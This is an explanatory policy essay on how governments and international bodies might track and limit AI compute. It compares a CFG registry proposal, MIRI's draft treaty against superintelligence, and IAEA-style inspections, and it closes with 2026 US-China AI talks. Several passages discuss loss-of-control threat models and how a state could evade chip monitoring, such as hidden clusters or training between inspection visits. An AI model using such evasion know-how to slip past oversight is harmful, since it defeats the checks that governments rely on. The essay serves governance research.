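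Governments can misuse the information too. A president could threaten to restrict a company's models because its chief executive had criticised him, or leak its compute plans to a competitor he favoured. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Secretary of Commerce to halt work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but it would limit that power. A first order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

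Assigning data collection and enforcement to separate agencies would reduce both dangers. The Energy Information Administration, part of the Department of Energy, already works roughly like this. It can compel energy companies to supply data, and by law its head can collect and publish that data without other officials' approval. A similar statistical office for AI compute could sit within the Department of Commerce, publish totals on a fixed schedule and pass individual records to a regulator only under conditions set by law. It could use existing staff and would have no stake in whether a particular model reached the market. Its weakness would be enforcement, because a company that wanted to hide a cluster would have less to fear from a statistical office than from an agency that could stop its training run.

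## Proposals for an international tracking body

A national office can demand reports only from companies subject to its country's laws. A company in Singapore could buy chips designed in California and made in Taiwan, install them in Malaysia and rent them to a developer in China, and each government would see at most part of the record.

A government that wants to limit AI also has reason to look abroad, because a limit on its own companies alone may achieve little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but there are certainly enough chips in other countries. By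 Epoch AI's estimates, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, or some 2.7 million H100-equivalents. That is enough for more than 200 clusters that could each complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in nine months.

### The International Compute Governance Consortium

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a body that would mainly collect information. Its paper *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, written for Italy's 2024 G7 presidency, asks the G7 countries to back an International Compute Governance Consortium. The Consortium would develop standards for the responsible use and distribution of compute. Any country could join, and the members would govern it together. CFG thinks international action cannot work without countries such as China, and suggests recruiting them through the G20,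 which includes China and India.

The Consortium would keep a Global Compute Registry. Suppose a Canadian cloud company owns a cluster of 30,000 chips and rents 20,000 of them to a developer in India. The company would report the cluster's location and computing power. It would also verify the developer's identity and report the type, purpose and risks of the model the developer plans to train. If the company later sold some of the chips, it would have to report the sale, especially if the buyer was in a country outside the Consortium.

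Every year the Consortium would publish the amount of compute in the world and a forecast of its growth. Owners' reports would improve on Epoch AI's estimates for the member countries, but the Consortium would still have to estimate compute in other countries.

The Consortium's other main task would be a Compute Resource Impact Assessment. It would set and regularly adjust a compute threshold above which training counts as high-risk. It would also study which regions, industries and groups of people have access to compute, because CFG worries that poorer regions are missing out on useful, low-risk research. The assessment would also cover environmental effects, such as the carbon footprint of clusters and chip factories.

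Only member states could require owners to report, through their own laws, though CFG writes as if reporting would be mandatory. The proposal includes no inspectors or penalties and leaves the size threshold for clusters undefined. The Consortium could not enter a data centre to check a report, stop a training run or make a country join. CFG leaves control over access to compute to a possible later organisation, which the registry would help prepare for.

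The plan also relied on national reporting rules that the Consortium could combine, including the American rule that President Trump has since revoked. Unless Congress or a later president restores the reporting requirement, the registry would lack reports on most of the world's AI compute, which is in the United States.

### A treaty with inspectors and limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants a much more powerful body because it has a different aim. Its researchers believe that a superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and they want governments to prevent anyone from building one. Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains the treaty's fifteen articles.

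The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously, and other countries would join the agreement later. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor their use and update the thresholds. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

Anyone could train a model with up to 10^22 FLOP without approval. Above that, a developer would have to give the technical body its code, data and expected FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run. The body's staff could ask for data about the model at agreed points and pause the run if they were alarmed. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, as would post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The body could authorise some specialised runs, such as those for medical purposes.

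These limits are far below current practice. Training Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single chip, took about 1.7×10^24 FLOP, so the agreement would have banned it.

Countries would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. At the speed Meta's chips reached, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and about five years to perform 10^24. A hidden cluster just below the limit could therefore do a run that requires approval, but it would be too slow for most runs the treaty bans.

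The technical body would also monitor chip factories and approve sales of advanced chips. If nobody could verify what the chips in a facility were doing, the facility would have to close. Members could request inspections at short notice. The United States and China would also continue to use their own intelligence services to monitor each other.

A government accused of breaking the agreement would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. In an emergency, or after other methods had failed, members could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that time, it would have to cooperate while the other members made sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

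Other designs would give an international body less power than this but more than the Consortium would have. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), written by a group of independent scientists, describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Compute providers would check the notice before giving the developer access to a large number of chips, and governments could later turn the system into a licensing scheme. Ansari lists several more proposals, including Belfield's for an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

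| | Consortium (CFG) | Notice before training (UN Scientific Advisory Board) | Draft treaty (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country, with G7 backing | Not settled | The United States and China, then as many others as possible |
| Declarations | Large clusters, their owners, users and uses | Plans to train highly capable models | Chips, chip production, and training runs above 10^22 FLOP |
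| Inspectors | None | Compute providers check the notices | The technical body, the United States and China |
| Size covered | "Large-scale" clusters, no number | Large training runs, no number | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| After a breach | Nothing specified | The provider refuses access | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, and in extreme cases an attack |

### How nuclear inspectors check a country's accounts

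Advocates of an international body often point to nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks that countries use their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. Almost every country without nuclear weapons accepts these checks under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how the checks work and how effective they have been. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI.

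1. The plant's operator keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium. The government sends them to the IAEA, along with the plant's design.
2. Inspectors usually visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. They also make visits at random times, with at least 24 hours' notice.
3. They count and weigh containers and measure radiation. Quick checks of many containers can reveal that someone has emptied a few of them. Precise measurements of a random sample can reveal that someone has taken a little from each.
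4. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stored material.
5. If the figures do not add up, the inspectors ask for an explanation, count again or request wider access. If they still cannot confirm that the country is complying, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council without having to prove that any material is missing.

Governments then decide what to do, because the treaty itself sets no penalties.

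Even false declarations are useful, because detailed claims are easier to disprove than vague ones. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. The IAEA noted this when it reported its conclusion that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

According to Baker, no country has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a plant under these safeguards. The failures happened at secret sites, which the standard agreements were not designed to find. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built such sites, and Iraq came close to having a weapon in the early 1990s.

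Governments responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any place in a country and test it for traces of nuclear material. More than half of the countries concerned have adopted it. Baker found no major failure under the protocol, but it has faced few hard tests. Baker found only one country, Iran, that had pursued a weapons programme while under it, and Iran denies that it wanted a weapon. The IAEA still depends mainly on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look.

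### What carries over to chips

The accounting methods used in nuclear safeguards work well for AI chips too. Inspectors can give each chip a unique identity, compare a country's declaration with manufacturers' records, check chips at random and seal chips that are in storage. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centres would cost no more than nuclear safeguards, for which the IAEA had about $150 million in 2022. However, the world's stock of AI chips has grown enormously since his estimate.

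Timing inspections is harder. Nuclear inspectors can come once a month or less often because building a weapon takes time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so its owner could start a forbidden run after one monthly visit and finish before the next. Inspectors would have to stay at the site or have reliable records of what the chips did between visits. The MIRI draft would at first give them continuous access.

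Secret sites would also be harder to confirm. Enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, but training a model leaves no such trace. If the owner removed the chips before an inspection, the power lines and cooling equipment would show only that the building had been some kind of data centre.

The biggest difference from nuclear inspection is that inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for a weapon, but a chip looks the same after a legal training run as after an illegal one. Baker finds no nuclear precedent for checking what someone has done with software. A treaty on the use of chips would need something like Shavit's method for checking training runs, which is not ready. A treaty on how safe a model is would be harder still to write. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*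 (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that nobody has an equivalent way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly thinks that outsiders can now, or will soon be able to, verify the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and inference, but not the inner workings of a model. A body that only tracks compute would need to verify only the first three.

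Rival governments would still want proof that nobody had tampered with the equipment. The board reports that experts disagree widely about whether hardware could provide it, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Ansari argues that the hardware should only have to reveal tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, so that even a state able to break the seal would risk discovery.

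Nuclear inspectors also have the advantage that the amount of material needed for a bomb does not change much. The IAEA uses a figure of 8 kilograms for plutonium. Critics say its figures are several times too high, but physics sets a minimum. No such minimum is known for the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

### Military and commercial secrets

Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors near computers that their armed forces use, and companies may fear for their models and data. The Soviet Union had a similar concern in the arms talks of the early 1970s, when it rejected inspections because it feared espionage. Under treaties signed in 1987 and 1991, however, it and the United States told each other where they kept their missiles. They also stationed monitors outside each other's missile factories to check what came out of the gates, but the monitors did not enter the factories.

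Baker describes many precautions that made nuclear inspections acceptable. The host country could escort inspectors everywhere, examine their equipment, and cover warheads during a visit. In 1998 the IAEA reported that it knew of no proven leak of safeguards information since 1970.

These precedents support a register more than checks on how countries use their chips. A government that has disclosed where its missile bases are could probably accept disclosing where its data centres are. But inspectors can count missiles without learning how they work, while to check a training run they may need access to the code, the data or the model, which the owner wants to protect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts such as a site's location or capacity could reveal other strategic information.

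The board suggests that rival states could jointly build and guard neutral data centres and run the most sensitive computations there. This might work for a few checks, but a country is unlikely to move its military computing into a building it shares with a rival. An agreement could exempt military clusters, but a government that wanted to cheat would then do its forbidden training there.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether monitoring continues in a crisis. The 1991 START treaty let either side suspend nearly all monitoring when it needed to disperse its nuclear forces to protect them. A similar clause for chips would make the agreement easier to sign, but it would allow monitoring to stop when each side had the most reason to fear a secret training run.

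### American and Chinese interests

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so it would give up more under any common limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would sacrifice this lead, but argue that the lead is worth little if whoever wins the race loses control of the AI it builds. This argument will persuade only governments that share their view of the danger.

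A register without limits would require the United States to give up less. Outsiders already know more about American clusters than about Chinese ones, so Washington might learn more than it revealed. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials make a similar case for talks on AI safety, which they think could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. The same argument could discourage Beijing from joining a register.

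An honest declaration would be a special problem for China because it would have to include smuggled chips. A list of those chips with their serial numbers would help American prosecutors trace the sellers. The United States might have to promise not to use the list this way, which would be hard to defend in Congress. In return for declaring its chips, China would get some assurance about a rival with far more chips, and perhaps a say over what that rival does with them.

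Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they do not want to rely on voluntary declarations. They would use supply records, power readings, whistleblower reports and espionage to find existing chips. Their plan goes much further than OHGOOD, the chip register Adam Jones proposed, and would require intelligence services to share information they normally keep to themselves.

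### Control by the countries with the most compute

Under the MIRI draft, every member would have to open its clusters to inspection, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the council. Since the council decides unanimously, either could presumably block a finding against itself. A smaller country accused of the same violation would have no veto and could lose its chips, or face an attack, on the decision of governments it had no part in choosing.

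Scher and colleagues argue that the arrangement reflects where power lies, since no agreement can work without the two countries, and that a small council can change the rules quickly when the technology changes. The council could later admit other countries, and countries that joined could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal too, because it allows five countries to keep their nuclear weapons. Many other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The five helped overcome this fear by volunteering to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants. The United States and China could make a comparable offer by opening their commercial data centres to inspectors from other countries.

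The Consortium would be fairer, since its members would govern it together and study who lacks access to compute. But a body in which every country has a say may take years to agree on a threshold, and it could do little if one of the two largest owners of compute ignored it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are smaller but have some leverage. They are essential to the chip supply, so a body that tracked chips from the factory would need their cooperation from the start.

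### Smaller and smaller clusters

A treaty may become ineffective even if every member obeys it. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall equally fast to provide the same protection. The limit would start at 16 H100-equivalents and fall to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then be looking for individual machines in offices and homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

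Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, as much as two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery could make the limits obsolete before the council could meet. This worry became more concrete when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

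Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research itself. The agreement would ban or control work on more efficient training methods, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. It would allow narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work, and governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment someone thought of it.

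This part of the draft is the hardest to accept and to enforce. Ideas about AI are spread across universities and companies in many countries. Scher and colleagues concede that a system for tracking researchers could help authoritarian governments, but they consider superintelligence the greater threat to freedom because one to ten people might control it.

Even without restrictions on research, an international body could track the largest owners of compute, who will probably remain ahead of everyone else, but it could not guarantee that nobody was training a dangerous model in secret. An agreement that depends on such a guarantee would need regular reviews, and its members would have to decide in advance what to do when the guarantee no longer holds.

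### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China resumed discussing AI risks in 2026, but they have not announced any plan to count compute. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to a new round of AI safety talks. In September they discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

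During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the visit produced no formal AI agreement. President Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

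US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

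Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

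Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count new American restrictions on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship. It will be hard to persuade China to declare its chips while the United States is trying to stop it from getting more.

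An alert channel is still a plausible first step. Baker finds that every strong system of nuclear verification grew out of a weaker one, and he recommends starting with an incomplete system that governments can expand quickly when they want to. In MIRI's outline of the steps toward its treaty, the two governments set up secure channels, tell each other about their AI hardware and give notice of major training runs before they negotiate any limits. Each government would already have begun tracking chips at home, which the United States does not yet do.
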